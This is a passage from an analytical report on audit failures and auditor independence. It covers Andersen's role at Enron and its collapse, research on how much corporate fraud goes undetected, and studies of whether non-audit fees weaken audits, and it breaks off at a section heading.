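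When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 fell by $508 million, or 19 percent, and its reported debt for 2000 rose by $628 million. Enron also used a group of entities known as the Raptors, which supposedly insured it against losses on its investments. Only Enron had a substantial stake in them, so it was in effect insuring itself. Powers and colleagues believed that such arrangements had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

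Andersen had helped to design many of these transactions and billed $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's partnerships and a related one called Chewco. *Enron scathed in report* (CNN Money, 2002) records the Powers report's conclusion that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (Accountancy Age, 2002), Andersen replied that the report was a "self-review" meant to shield Enron's directors. Andersen had a point, because Powers, Troubh and Winokur sat on Enron's board, Winokur had chaired its finance committee, and they had seen only some of Andersen's working papers.

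The Senate investigators' evidence is harder to dismiss because much of it comes from Andersen's own files. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, briefed Enron's audit committee on the company's accounting. His talking points listed nine practices, each rated high-risk in at least one respect. According to a handwritten note on the page, many of them "push limits", but Andersen was "on board with all of these". Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. Its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the "maximum" risk category, and one of the comments explaining why was "Form over substance transactions."

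In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen found many of the problems and failed mainly at reporting them. It told the audit committee about the risks in some form, though the committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, remembered Andersen mostly expressing comfort. At the 1999 meeting it did not ask Enron to change anything. Andersen also failed at detection, learning of a suspected fraud involving Chewco only in the autumn of 2001, four years after Enron set up Chewco.

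### The decision to keep Enron

On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email summarising the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the size of the partnership deals and Enron's dependence on such deals to meet its financial targets. They decided to keep the client because Andersen appeared to have "the appropriate people and processes in place" to manage the risk. They also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015).

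Many accounts of the scandal treat that estimate as the reason for the decision. This is an inference, because the email gives a different reason and any firm reviewing a client would consider its fees. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, argued on television that the money could not have mattered much because Enron accounted for "a fraction of 1 percent" of the fees of a $10 billion organisation, CFO reported. The $52 million that Enron paid in 2000 was indeed about half of 1 percent, but $100 million would have been a full 1 percent.

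The argument is weaker for individual auditors. Enron was Andersen's largest American client, and more than 100 accountants worked on its audit. A global firm could have survived losing Enron, but for a partner like Duncan, most of his career depended on the account.

The removal of Carl Bass is stronger evidence of client pressure than the February meeting. Bass was a senior partner who oversaw Andersen's advice to Enron on difficult accounting questions. Berardino visited Enron's headquarters in February 2001, and in March Andersen took Bass off that role at Enron's request. According to the Department of Justice, Andersen removed a top accountant whose advice Enron disliked, explaining that this person was "not sufficiently on board with Enron's accounting attitude". Enron got a stricter accountant removed from its audit without changing audit firms, so a study that counts auditor changes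 would have missed the episode.

Andersen's internal review also failed to stop the audit team from letting Enron combine the results of the four Raptors, which hid heavy losses in some of them. Andersen's accounting experts considered this a "black and white" violation of the rules, but senior managers discovered only in September 2001 that the team had approved it.

The Senate investigators found that Enron's directors knew nothing of Bass's removal or the reason for Berardino's visit. Jaedicke had chaired the audit committee for more than ten years but "rarely" spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. No other committee member the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned the firm. When Senator Collins asked whether an auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, Jaedicke replied that such auditors "would not last very long".

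The documents show that Andersen knew the accounting was risky, approved it and gave way to Enron over who would review it. Nobody in them admits to approving a figure to protect fees. Colleagues knew Duncan as a strong "client advocate". He may have knowingly let errors pass, or he may have come to believe in Enron's methods after years of helping to devise them. He refused to testify to Congress, and the handwritten note fits either explanation.

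### The shredding, the trial and the reversal

By 2001 Andersen had spent $512 million settling lawsuits over poor audits of four earlier clients, including the rubbish-collection company Waste Management. In June 2001 it paid the SEC a record $7 million fine over Waste Management and accepted an order, which the Department of Justice likened to probation, barring future violations of securities law.

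This history gave Andersen a reason to hide its work on Enron. On 9 October 2001, Nancy Temple, one of its lawyers, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable" and that a correction of Enron's accounts would probably lead to a charge of violating the June order. Three days later, she emailed a Houston partner and suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's document policy. The policy required staff to keep the papers supporting the final audit opinion and destroy the rest, but it prohibited destruction when a lawsuit or government investigation threatened.

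Andersen received a copy of the SEC's first letter to Enron on 19 October. On 23 October Duncan called an urgent meeting and told the whole team to follow the document-retention policy. Staff shredded paper and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files until 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. Temple told congressional investigators that the intention had been to make sure staff properly documented their conclusions. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's January 2002 hearing, *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), the chairman said investigators had not found one Andersen employee who objected.

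Once auditors have signed bad accounts, the threat of penalties gives them more reason to hide what they did. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by creating a separate crime of destroying documents to obstruct a federal matter, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, and a jury convicted it that June of corruptly persuading its employees to destroy evidence. The sentence was five years' probation and a $500,000 fine, trivial for a firm of Andersen's size. But a firm with a criminal conviction could not keep auditing listed companies, and Andersen stopped at the end of August.

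The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the crime required awareness of wrongdoing and a link between destroying the documents and a particular proceeding. eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the court as finding it "striking how little culpability the instructions required".

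The reversal did not clear Andersen. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* points out that the court ruled on a faulty jury instruction and did not decide whether the firm had behaved properly. The trial was also about the destruction of documents, not the quality of Andersen's audits, so the sanction that finished the firm is poor evidence that the law punishes auditors for going easy on clients.

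### Was Andersen worse than its rivals?

If Andersen was an unusually bad firm, Enron is weak evidence about auditors in general. In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, Eisenberg and Macey (2004) compared restatements by about 1,000 large listed companies from 1997 to 2001. They found no significant difference between the restatement rates of Andersen's clients and those of the other large audit firms' clients, after allowing for client size, region, industry and year. Restatements rose sharply during the period, but Andersen's share of them did not.

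*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) later made a broader comparison, of 483 Andersen clients and 1,426 clients of the other four large firms from 1998 to 2000, all with assets above $750 million. Andersen's clients restated their accounts for those years in 16.4 percent of cases, against 13.9 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A slightly smaller share of Andersen's clients faced lawsuits for securities fraud, 7.0 percent against 8.0. A statistical score that predicts misstatements from a company's accounts flagged 32 percent of Andersen's clients and 39 percent of its rivals'.

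Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, may have been different from the rest of the firm. Krishnan (2005) found that its clients were slower to recognise bad news in their earnings than the Houston clients of other large auditors. Krishnan and Visvanathan (2009), cited by Dyck and colleagues, also found more earnings management among the office's clients. But when Dyck and colleagues matched Andersen's large Texas clients with similar companies audited by its rivals, they found no significant difference. Their sample covered the whole state and only large companies, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A weak office in an ordinary firm would fit the idea that pressure acts on the partners who depend on a client.

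A firm that was better than its rivals at keeping misstatements hidden could also have had a normal restatement rate. The misstatement scores partly address this problem because they do not depend on discovery, but they are noisy. The evidence is still good enough to reject the view that Andersen was far worse than its rivals, which makes its behaviour at Enron more worrying because other firms may be prone to it too.

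### Do investors and clients punish a discredited auditor?

Andersen's collapse appears to show that even a large audit firm can lose its other clients after a scandal. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) tested this with share prices. Andersen admitted on 10 January 2002 that its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and over the next three days its other clients' shares fell by more than market movements would predict. Shares of the Houston office's clients fell further. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lost confidence in Andersen's audits.

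Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued instead, in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, that other news explained the fall. The objection is plausible because Andersen's clients differed from those of the other four firms. In the data of Dyck and colleagues, 20.5 percent of Andersen's large clients were utilities, compared with 11.9 percent at the other firms, and its clients carried more debt. Bad news for energy companies that week would have hurt Andersen's clients whatever investors thought of their auditor. The larger fall in Houston is open to the same objection, because so many companies there are in the energy business.

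Even if investors' doubts about Andersen did cause its clients' share prices to fall, there could be two explanations. Investors might have stopped believing the audited figures, or they might have realised that a failing audit firm could no longer pay damages if those figures turned out to be false. The first explanation depends on reputation, and the second, which accounting researchers call the insurance effect, depends on liability.

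Client departures are also hard to interpret, because a company that left after the indictment may have thought Andersen's audits were fine but doubted that the firm would survive until the next one. At one point in the crisis, 143 of Andersen's 2,311 corporate clients had left, or about 6 percent, according to Mises Daily's *The Demise of Arthur Andersen*. By then the firm was laying off about 7,000 of its 26,000 American employees. The rest of its listed clients had to leave within months because Andersen could no longer legally audit them.

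Researchers have therefore looked at countries where investors rarely sue auditors. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) studied Germany, where the law strongly protects auditors from shareholders' claims. KPMG had audited ComROAD, a technology company that had invented most of its sales. Shares in KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3 percent around the main events of the scandal, and more clients than usual left KPMG that year. Investors had little prospect of recovering damages from KPMG even before the scandal, so the fall in share prices suggests that they were reacting to the harm to its reputation.

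Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) examined ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, after a huge fraud at its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company. About a quarter of the audit firm's clients left. In the earlier model, this is a large share of the bond, and it was lost in a country where lawsuits against auditors played almost no role. However, the Japanese regulator had also suspended ChuoAoyama for two months, which gave clients a practical reason to leave as well as a signal of poor quality.

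The German and Japanese cases are better evidence that reputation disciplines auditors than the Andersen case is. But they only show how clients and investors react once a scandal is public.

### How much fraud normally stays hidden

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers every reported fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting the frauds. Detection did not rely on investors, the SEC or auditors, although one might expect it to. The study leaves out frauds that nobody reported, but Dyck and colleagues used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many there were.

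About a fifth of large listed companies used Andersen in 2001, and all of them had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to look for frauds like Enron's, as did journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, and compared former Andersen clients with companies that had used other auditors.

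Suppose that a share f of companies in both groups were committing fraud, that normal scrutiny exposes a share d of frauds, and that the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed all of them. Then:

(rate exposed at other companies) ÷ (rate exposed at former Andersen clients) = (f × d) ÷ (f × 1) = d

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out, leaving the share that normal scrutiny detects. Dyck and colleagues report the total number of cases and the ratio for four measures of misconduct, from which the counts in each group follow:

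| Measure | 353 former Andersen clients | 2,404 other companies | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC enforcement cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Their best estimate is that 33 percent of fraud is normally detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It combines the first two measures, since a new auditor is more likely to notice false accounts than, say, secret price-fixing. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a substantial lawsuit. Dividing this by 0.33 gives the paper's main result, that about 10 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud at any time.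 An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven companies was engaged in it.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the true detection rate would be 1.5 × 33, or about 50 percent. Dyck and colleagues support the assumption with their comparison for 1998 to 2000, but most of those measures count only detected misconduct. They also repeated the test for 2004 to 2006 and found no significant difference between the groups, which makes it unlikely that Andersen's clients were in more fraud-prone businesses. The later test doesn't rule out that Andersen had been a more lenient auditor, because by then its former clients had been using other firms for years.

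The other assumption, that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, is certainly too strong, but the error makes normal detection look better than it was, so the estimate is cautious. If scrutiny had exposed only 80 percent of frauds at Andersen's former clients, the true detection rate would be about 27 percent. Attention to accounting fraud also increased at other companies after Enron, which would bias the estimate in the same direction.

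Some of these estimates are uncertain. The one in the first row of the table depends on seven companies, four of them evidently in communications and transport. When Dyck and colleagues left that industry out, the estimate doubled from 29 to 59 percent. The same exclusion moved the estimate from restatements only from 34 to 36 percent, so that estimate deserves more trust, though a restatement may correct an honest mistake. The 10 percent figure applies a detection rate from one kind of misconduct to another. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47 percent would lower it to 7 percent. All the lawsuits ended in settlements, so the frauds in them remain allegations.

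Separate evidence supports this general picture. Krishnan and colleagues (2007), whom Dyck and colleagues cite, studied companies that moved to one of the four remaining large firms. The new auditors issued going-concern opinions to 5.6 percent of Andersen's large former clients, compared with 2.3 percent of similar companies. The result was reversed for small companies, probably because the large firms had turned away Andersen's riskiest small clients. When Dyck and colleagues followed small companies to whichever auditor they found, restatements were again more common among Andersen's former clients.

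Andersen's former clients also chose and paid their new auditors, so these results suggest that client payment does not determine how strict an audit will be. The new auditors had help from journalists and short sellers, and in about a quarter of cases the same partner moved with the client. Even so, client-paid auditors appear to have been considerably stricter when the danger of missing something was fresh in their minds.

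A detection rate of one third also seems high enough to deter an auditor who thinks only about money. In the earlier example, a 33 percent chance of discovery would raise the small firm's expected cost of giving way to about $66,000, far more than the $20,000 it expected to lose by standing firm. The deterrent is weaker in practice because most concessions concern debatable estimates, which are much less likely than outright fraud to come to light. And when a fraud does emerge, the auditor can often say that the client deceived it too.

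### Failures since Andersen

Investigators read Andersen's files because Enron went bankrupt. If a similar company had recovered, nobody outside the audit firm would have seen notes like Duncan's. Enron is therefore good evidence that a client's influence inside even a very large audit firm can weaken an audit, but it can't show how often this happens. It also predates the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, so later failures help show whether stronger rules and the memory of Andersen's collapse solved the problem.

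Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. EY, one of the four remaining large firms, had approved its accounts for about a decade, although the *Financial Times* had questioned them since 2015. German law at the time capped an auditor's liability for negligence towards a listed company at €4 million. The damage to EY's reputation led Commerzbank and other prominent clients to drop the firm. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for two years. EY survived. It had a large business beyond Wirecard to protect and had seen Andersen collapse, but it still did not check the missing money properly in time.

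BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, had much less reputation to lose. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of faking audit work that companies had relied on in more than 1,500 filings. The SEC said the firm's staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban on auditing listed companies. Until then BF Borgers had attracted hundreds of clients, most of them small companies that needed an auditor's signature to stay listed. The risk of losing a reputation for strictness does not deter an auditor from lax work if its clients never wanted strict audits.

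## Non-audit fees and the quality of audits

Enron paid Andersen slightly more for consulting than for auditing, and many critics concluded that the consulting had softened the audit. Enron's mix of fees was not unusual. In 2000 Sprint, a telephone company, paid Ernst & Young $2.5 million for its audit and $63.8 million for other work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001). Since then, researchers have published more than 100 studies on whether non-audit fees weaken audits or make investors trust them less.

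### How consulting could weaken or improve an audit

Non-audit services are the consulting, tax and other work that an auditor sells to a company it also audits. The argument that they do harm extends DeAngelo's account of why auditors want to keep clients. An auditor who upsets a client may lose its consulting contracts too, and consulting usually earns higher profit margins than auditing. Managers can also cut off this income discreetly, because a listed American company has to announce that it has dismissed its auditor but can give next year's consulting contract to another firm without explaining why.

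*The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) describes several other dangers. Auditors may have to check their own colleagues' work, such as a new accounting system. Consultants depend on managers' trust, and auditors from the same firm may become too sympathetic to those managers. In Antle's 1984 model, managers can use consulting contracts as disguised side payments for a lenient audit.

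The opposite argument is that consulting teaches an audit firm things that improve its audits, an effect researchers call knowledge spillover. A firm that plans a company's taxes learns how the company's subsidiaries fit together and which large transactions are coming, so its auditors may notice a strange entry they would otherwise miss. Francis (2004), cited by Quick and colleagues, argued that tax work should be especially useful for judging whether a struggling company will survive.

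Both arguments can be right about the same audit. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an auditor finds 80 percent of material problems and reports 90 percent of those, for an audit quality of 72 percent. If consulting helps the auditor find 88 percent of problems but leads it to report only 82 percent of those, quality is still 0.88 × 0.82, or 72 percent. A researcher looking at the published accounts would see no effect, although the auditor now withholds 18 percent of the problems it finds instead of 10 percent.

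The knowledge that helps an auditor find errors can also increase the pressure not to report them. By making the audit cheaper to perform, it widens the existing auditor's cost advantage over rivals, so that auditor would lose more profit if the client left.

### American limits on non-audit services

The SEC revised its rules on auditor independence in late 2000, after almost 3,000 comment letters and four days of hearings. It argued that the largest accounting firms had built a complicated network of business ties with their audit clients, and that the firms' income from non-audit services had risen sharply. From February 2001, listed companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work.

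Palmrose, who held a professorship named after the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and sat on a panel reviewing audits at the time, called the episode a failure of the regulatory process. Palmrose complained, among other things, that the SEC had used the disclosures to suggest that large non-audit fees alone showed a lack of independence.

Sarbanes-Oxley went further in 2002. Section 201 bans auditors from providing nine broad types of service to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing accounting systems, valuations, actuarial work and internal audits. Section 202 requires the audit committee to approve any other service in advance, including tax advice, with an exception for small amounts. Audit firms can still sell consulting to companies they don't audit.

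The SEC then made companies report separate fees for audit-related services, tax services and everything else. Schrader and Wassell write in *Types of non-audit services and the value relevance of earnings* that the SEC expected this to help investors judge auditors' independence more accurately. By 2020, non-audit services had fallen to a record low share of auditor fees, according to Audit Analytics' *Nineteen-Year Review of Audit & Non-Audit Fee Trends* (2022).

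Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reported in September 2026 that the SEC planned to ease some post-Enron audit rules and that US accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Weaker limits on consulting would raise the firms' income, so the fees at risk presumably come from audit work that the rules now require.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect audit firms, has also proposed dropping some quality-control standards it adopted in 2024. One of those standards would require the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

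### The dispute over accruals

The 2001 disclosures let researchers study thousands of companies. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the statements that companies filed in the first few months of disclosure. An early version, described by Stanford GSB, covered more than 4,000 companies. Over 95 percent of them had bought non-audit services from their auditor, and over half had paid more for these services than for the audit.

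Frankel and colleagues calculated each company's fee ratio, its non-audit fees divided by the total fees it paid its auditor. Companies with higher ratios had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to meet analysts' forecasts exactly or slightly beat them. They were no more likely to slightly beat the previous year's profit.

The link with accruals was statistically significant but weak. Habib's *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (2012) pooled 42 studies and converted this study's result into a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. According to Habib, the drafters of Sarbanes-Oxley still relied on that study.

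Other researchers soon challenged it. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, argued that it had not allowed properly for how well companies were performing. Profitable companies tend to have high discretionary accruals anyway, and if they also buy more advice, that alone could produce the link. In this invented example, fees have no effect on the accounts at all:

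| | 100 companies with high fee ratios | 100 companies with low fee ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Very profitable companies | 60, with accruals of 4% of assets | 30, with accruals of 4% of assets |
| Other companies | 40, with accruals of 1% of assets | 70, with accruals of 1% of assets |
| Average accruals | 2.8% | 1.9% |

On average, companies with high fee ratios had extra accruals of 0.9 percent of assets. But the difference disappears within the group of very profitable companies and within the group of other companies.

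When Ashbaugh and colleagues adjusted for performance in a sample of 3,069 company-years, the link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts was no longer significant. Companies with high fee ratios did not have larger profit-raising accruals either. But they still had larger accruals when measured by size alone, regardless of whether they raised or lowered profit. That correlation was 0.04 in Habib's table, nearly as strong as the original.

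That remaining link must have come largely from accruals that lowered profit. These can also mislead, because managers sometimes understate profit in a good year and save the difference for a bad one. But auditors who give in to clients are more often accused of letting them overstate profit, and the adjusted data showed no sign of that.

The adjustment can also hide real manipulation. Suppose a lenient auditor lets a company raise its reported return on assets from 3 to 5 percent. The adjustment then compares the company with others that really earned 5 percent. Those companies normally have higher accruals than companies that earned 3 percent, so part of the false profit looks normal. The true effect could therefore lie between the two studies' estimates, though even the original estimate was small.

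Habib also describes a study by Reynolds, Deis and Francis (2004), who adjusted for companies' growth and found no link between the fee ratio and accruals.

### What the fee ratio measures

The fee ratio shows how a client's payments divide between auditing and other work, but not how much the auditor depends on them. Here are three invented clients of an audit office with a yearly income of $40 million:

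| Client | Audit fee | Non-audit fee | Fee ratio | Share of office income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $300,000 | 75% | 1% |
| B | $5 million | $5 million | 50% | 25% |
| C | $50,000 | $300,000 | 86% | 0.9% |

The fee ratio makes client A look like the greater threat to the auditor's independence, even though the office could lose A without much trouble and several partners might lose their jobs if client B left. Ghosh and colleagues object to the ratio for this reason, arguing that an auditor's incentive to give in to a client depends on that client's share of the firm's revenue.

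Client C buys the same amount of consulting as A but has the highest ratio of the three because its audit is cheap. If C's accounts are poor, the more likely reason may be that its auditor spent too little time checking them. Frankel and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, because companies that paid higher audit fees had smaller accruals and narrowly met forecasts less often.

Chung and Kallapur (2003) measured a client's fees against the revenue of the whole audit firm and of the local office, and found no significant link with discretionary accruals. Larcker and Richardson (2004) compared several measures in 5,103 company-years. The fee ratio had a weak positive correlation with accruals (0.02). For total fees the correlation was negative and stronger (−0.09), so companies that paid their auditors more tended to have smaller accruals. This agrees with Reynolds and Francis's finding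 that auditors were, if anything, stricter with important clients.

Companies had also disclosed non-audit fees for a short time in the late 1970s. In *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan studied data from 1978 to 1980, when the market was very different. They found no link between non-audit services and discretionary accruals, and companies that bought more of these services were less likely to have just met their earnings targets.

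These results give little support to the idea that consulting income makes auditors generally more lenient. They don't rule it out, because accruals models miss most manipulation of moderate size.

### Warnings to struggling companies

An auditor's decision to warn that a company may fail is a more direct test. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 financially distressed American companies and found that those with high fee ratios were about as likely as the others to receive a going-concern opinion. Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of these opinions. Ten found no link with non-audit fees, and four found that auditors with higher fees gave fewer warnings. In the other five, the result varied with circumstances such as the type of service or the auditor's expertise.

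A distressed company may not deserve a warning, so some researchers look only at companies that later went bankrupt and check whether the auditor had warned investors the year before. Robinson (2008) did this for 209 American companies and found that auditors who earned more from tax work were more likely to have given the warning. Other non-audit fees made no difference. This is some of the best evidence for knowledge spillover, since the auditors who earned more from tax work appear to have been right more often.

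Samples of bankrupt companies are usually small, however. Callaghan and colleagues (2009) studied only 92 and found no effect. If auditors issued warnings for half of such companies, and a researcher split the 92 into equal groups with high and low fees, even a gap of almost 20 percentage points between the groups could be due to chance. A study of this size can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

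### Restatements and types of service

Restatements are rarer than suspicious accruals but better evidence of a failed audit. *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used detailed fee data for 1995 to 2000, before companies had to publish it. According to the news report *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, the study compared 382 companies that had restated their accounts with 443 similar companies that had not.

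The results varied by service. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal audits had no significant link with restatements, although Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling either service to their audit clients. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work restated less often, while those that paid more for unspecified services restated more often.

Knowledge spillover could explain the tax result, but careful companies might also be more likely both to plan their taxes and to keep accurate books. The result for unspecified services is hard to use because it doesn't show which services were associated with the errors. An event such as a merger could also lead a company both to buy advice and to make errors.

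*Initial evidence on the association between nonaudit fees and restated financial statements* (Raghunandan, Read and Whisenant, 2003) tested whether companies that restated their financial statements had paid more in non-audit fees than expected for their size and business. It found no significant difference.

Studies of particular services give mixed support to the bans. Prawitt and colleagues (2012) found a lower risk of misleading accounts where the external auditor had also done internal audit work. But Gaver and Paterson (2014) found that insurers made poorer estimates of future claims when their auditor also supplied actuarial services. Such an auditor has to check a figure that its own firm helped to calculate, which the law was meant to prevent.

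The evidence on tax work has also become less favourable. Carr and colleagues (2021) and Choudhary and colleagues (2022) both linked such work to less accurate tax figures in companies' accounts. This counts against the spillover argument, because a tax adviser's knowledge should help most with tax figures.

A rule change allows a better test of whether selling tax services makes audits worse. In the mid-2000s the PCAOB restricted the tax services that auditors could sell to their clients, and companies bought fewer of these services from them. Lennox (2016) found no improvement in audit quality afterwards. According to Quick and colleagues, Lennox also found that before the limits, companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had more misstatements, which conflicts with Kinney and colleagues' result. But if tax work had caused those misstatements, they should have become rarer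 when companies bought less of it. The companies that bought the most tax services may instead have had more complicated accounts. The limits left much tax work legal, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of a complete ban.

### Future contracts and distracted offices

Most of these studies look at what a client paid its auditor in the same year. In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor gives way for income it still hopes to earn. Causholli and colleagues (2014) therefore looked at what clients bought later. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that went on to buy more non-audit services had shown more signs of managing their earnings. They had larger discretionary accruals, and more of them had moved ordinary costs into a separate category of one-off items, which makes the main business look more profitable. After the law took effect, the link disappeared.

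Knowledge spillover should not hide a loss of independence in this design, as it could in the earlier work, because an auditor can't have learned anything from a contract that hasn't started. Growth could still explain the link, because a company that is expanding quickly may have high accruals this year and need more advice next year. Causholli and colleagues also found no effect on going-concern opinions or restatements. Even so, the link disappeared after 2002, which suggests that the law may have removed a real temptation.

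Consulting could also weaken audits without any conflict of interest, if an office's best staff spend their time on more profitable work. Beardsley and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing local offices of American audit firms. Offices that earned a larger share of their fees from non-audit services had clients with more restatements and higher scores on a measure that predicts misstatements. The share of fees from tax services had no such link. The offices' clients looked no worse on two other measures of audit quality, discretionary accruals and narrowly met forecasts, but restatements are more reliable than either.

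Limits on what an auditor sells to its own audit clients would only partly prevent this problem, because staff can be just as busy advising other companies. Company filings don't show what audit firms earn from advising companies they don't audit. Lisic and colleagues (2019) therefore used audit firms' total consulting revenue, and found more restatements at firms that earned more from consulting before Sarbanes-Oxley but not afterwards. Donelson and colleagues (2020) studied audit firms that bought consulting businesses. Restatements became more common among clients of the offices involved if the new business had little to do with auditing, and less common if it was closely related. Distraction and knowledge spillover could both explain this pattern, since auditors can learn more from a related business.

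### What the reviews find

Habib's 42 studies contained about 89,000 observations. Positive numbers in the table mean that companies with higher fee ratios did worse. "Conservative accounting" means recording bad news more promptly than good news.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | 14 | 0.01 | −0.001 to 0.02 |
| Audit opinions and shareholder votes on the auditor | 14 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
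| Conservative accounting | 3 | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.002 |
| Restatements | 3 | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 |
| Reactions of investors and lenders | 8 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| All studies | 42 | 0.02 | 0.014 to 0.026 |

The overall correlation is statistically significant but tiny. Suppose a researcher split companies in half by fee ratio, and again by the quality of their accounts. A correlation of 0.02 would put about 51 percent of the high-ratio companies in the half with worse accounts, compared with 49 percent of the low-ratio companies. Habib calls the accruals result significant too, but its interval includes zero.

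Much of the small overall effect comes from studies of outsiders' opinions of the auditor. These are the eight studies of investors and lenders, and three of the 14 studies in the second row, which count shareholder votes. Averaging the other 31 studies in the same way gives a correlation of about 0.007, with an interval of roughly −0.001 to 0.016. Results also vary between studies much more than chance would explain, so the real uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest.

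When Habib used total fees instead of the fee ratio, the average correlation across 16 results was 0.009 and not significant. For accruals alone, the correlation was negative, which again suggests that auditors are not more lenient towards companies that pay them more.

Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022 and reached a similar conclusion. They found no clear evidence that non-audit fees reduce actual audit quality, but found that the fees usually make investors and others think worse of the audit. Studies from the United States, Australia and New Zealand mostly found no effect on actual quality, while most British studies found harm. Nearly every study covers a single country, so nobody knows what causes the difference.

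Quick and colleagues point out that studies with no significant result are harder to publish, so reviews of published work would make non-audit fees look more harmful than they are. Francis (2004), quoted by Habib, suspected the opposite bias in this case. Francis wrote that the accounting establishment disliked Frankel and colleagues' findings, and that leading journals then published several studies that failed to confirm them, although they rarely print such work. In a later assessment, *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* (2006), Francis nevertheless found "no smoking gun" connecting non-audit services with failed audits.

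### How an average can hide harm

Consulting fees might corrupt a few audits badly and not affect the rest. Suppose large fees lead auditors to accept false profits worth 4 percent of assets at 5 companies in every 100. The average company's accruals would then rise by only 0.2 percent of assets. Ordinary accruals vary so much that a study comparing 1,000 companies that pay large fees with 1,000 that don't would have a margin of error of about 0.5 percent of assets, and would probably miss the rise. If knowledge from consulting also helped auditors remove overstated profits worth 0.2 percent of assets at each of the other 95 companies, the average would barely change, even though shareholders in the 5 companies could lose most of their money.

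Larcker and Richardson used a statistical method that sorts companies into groups by how their fees and accruals are related. They found a positive link between the fee ratio and accruals in only about 8.5 percent of the sample.

Other studies suggest which companies are most at risk. Lim and colleagues (2013) found that higher non-audit fees were associated with worse accruals where large investment institutions owned few of the shares, and with better accruals where they owned many. These institutions probably watch managers and auditors more closely, so the benefits of the auditor's extra knowledge may outweigh the harm. Kanagaretnam and colleagues (2010) found that small banks that paid their auditors unusually high non-audit fees set aside too little for bad loans, but found no such pattern among large banks. Gul and colleagues (2007) found harm mainly among small clients and those with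 a new auditor.

Some of these results are probably due to chance. A researcher who tests ten groups in which fees have no effect has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent level. But several of the results concern small or weakly supervised companies, where theory predicts the most trouble, so chance is a less convincing explanation for all of the results.

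### Why investors dislike non-audit fees

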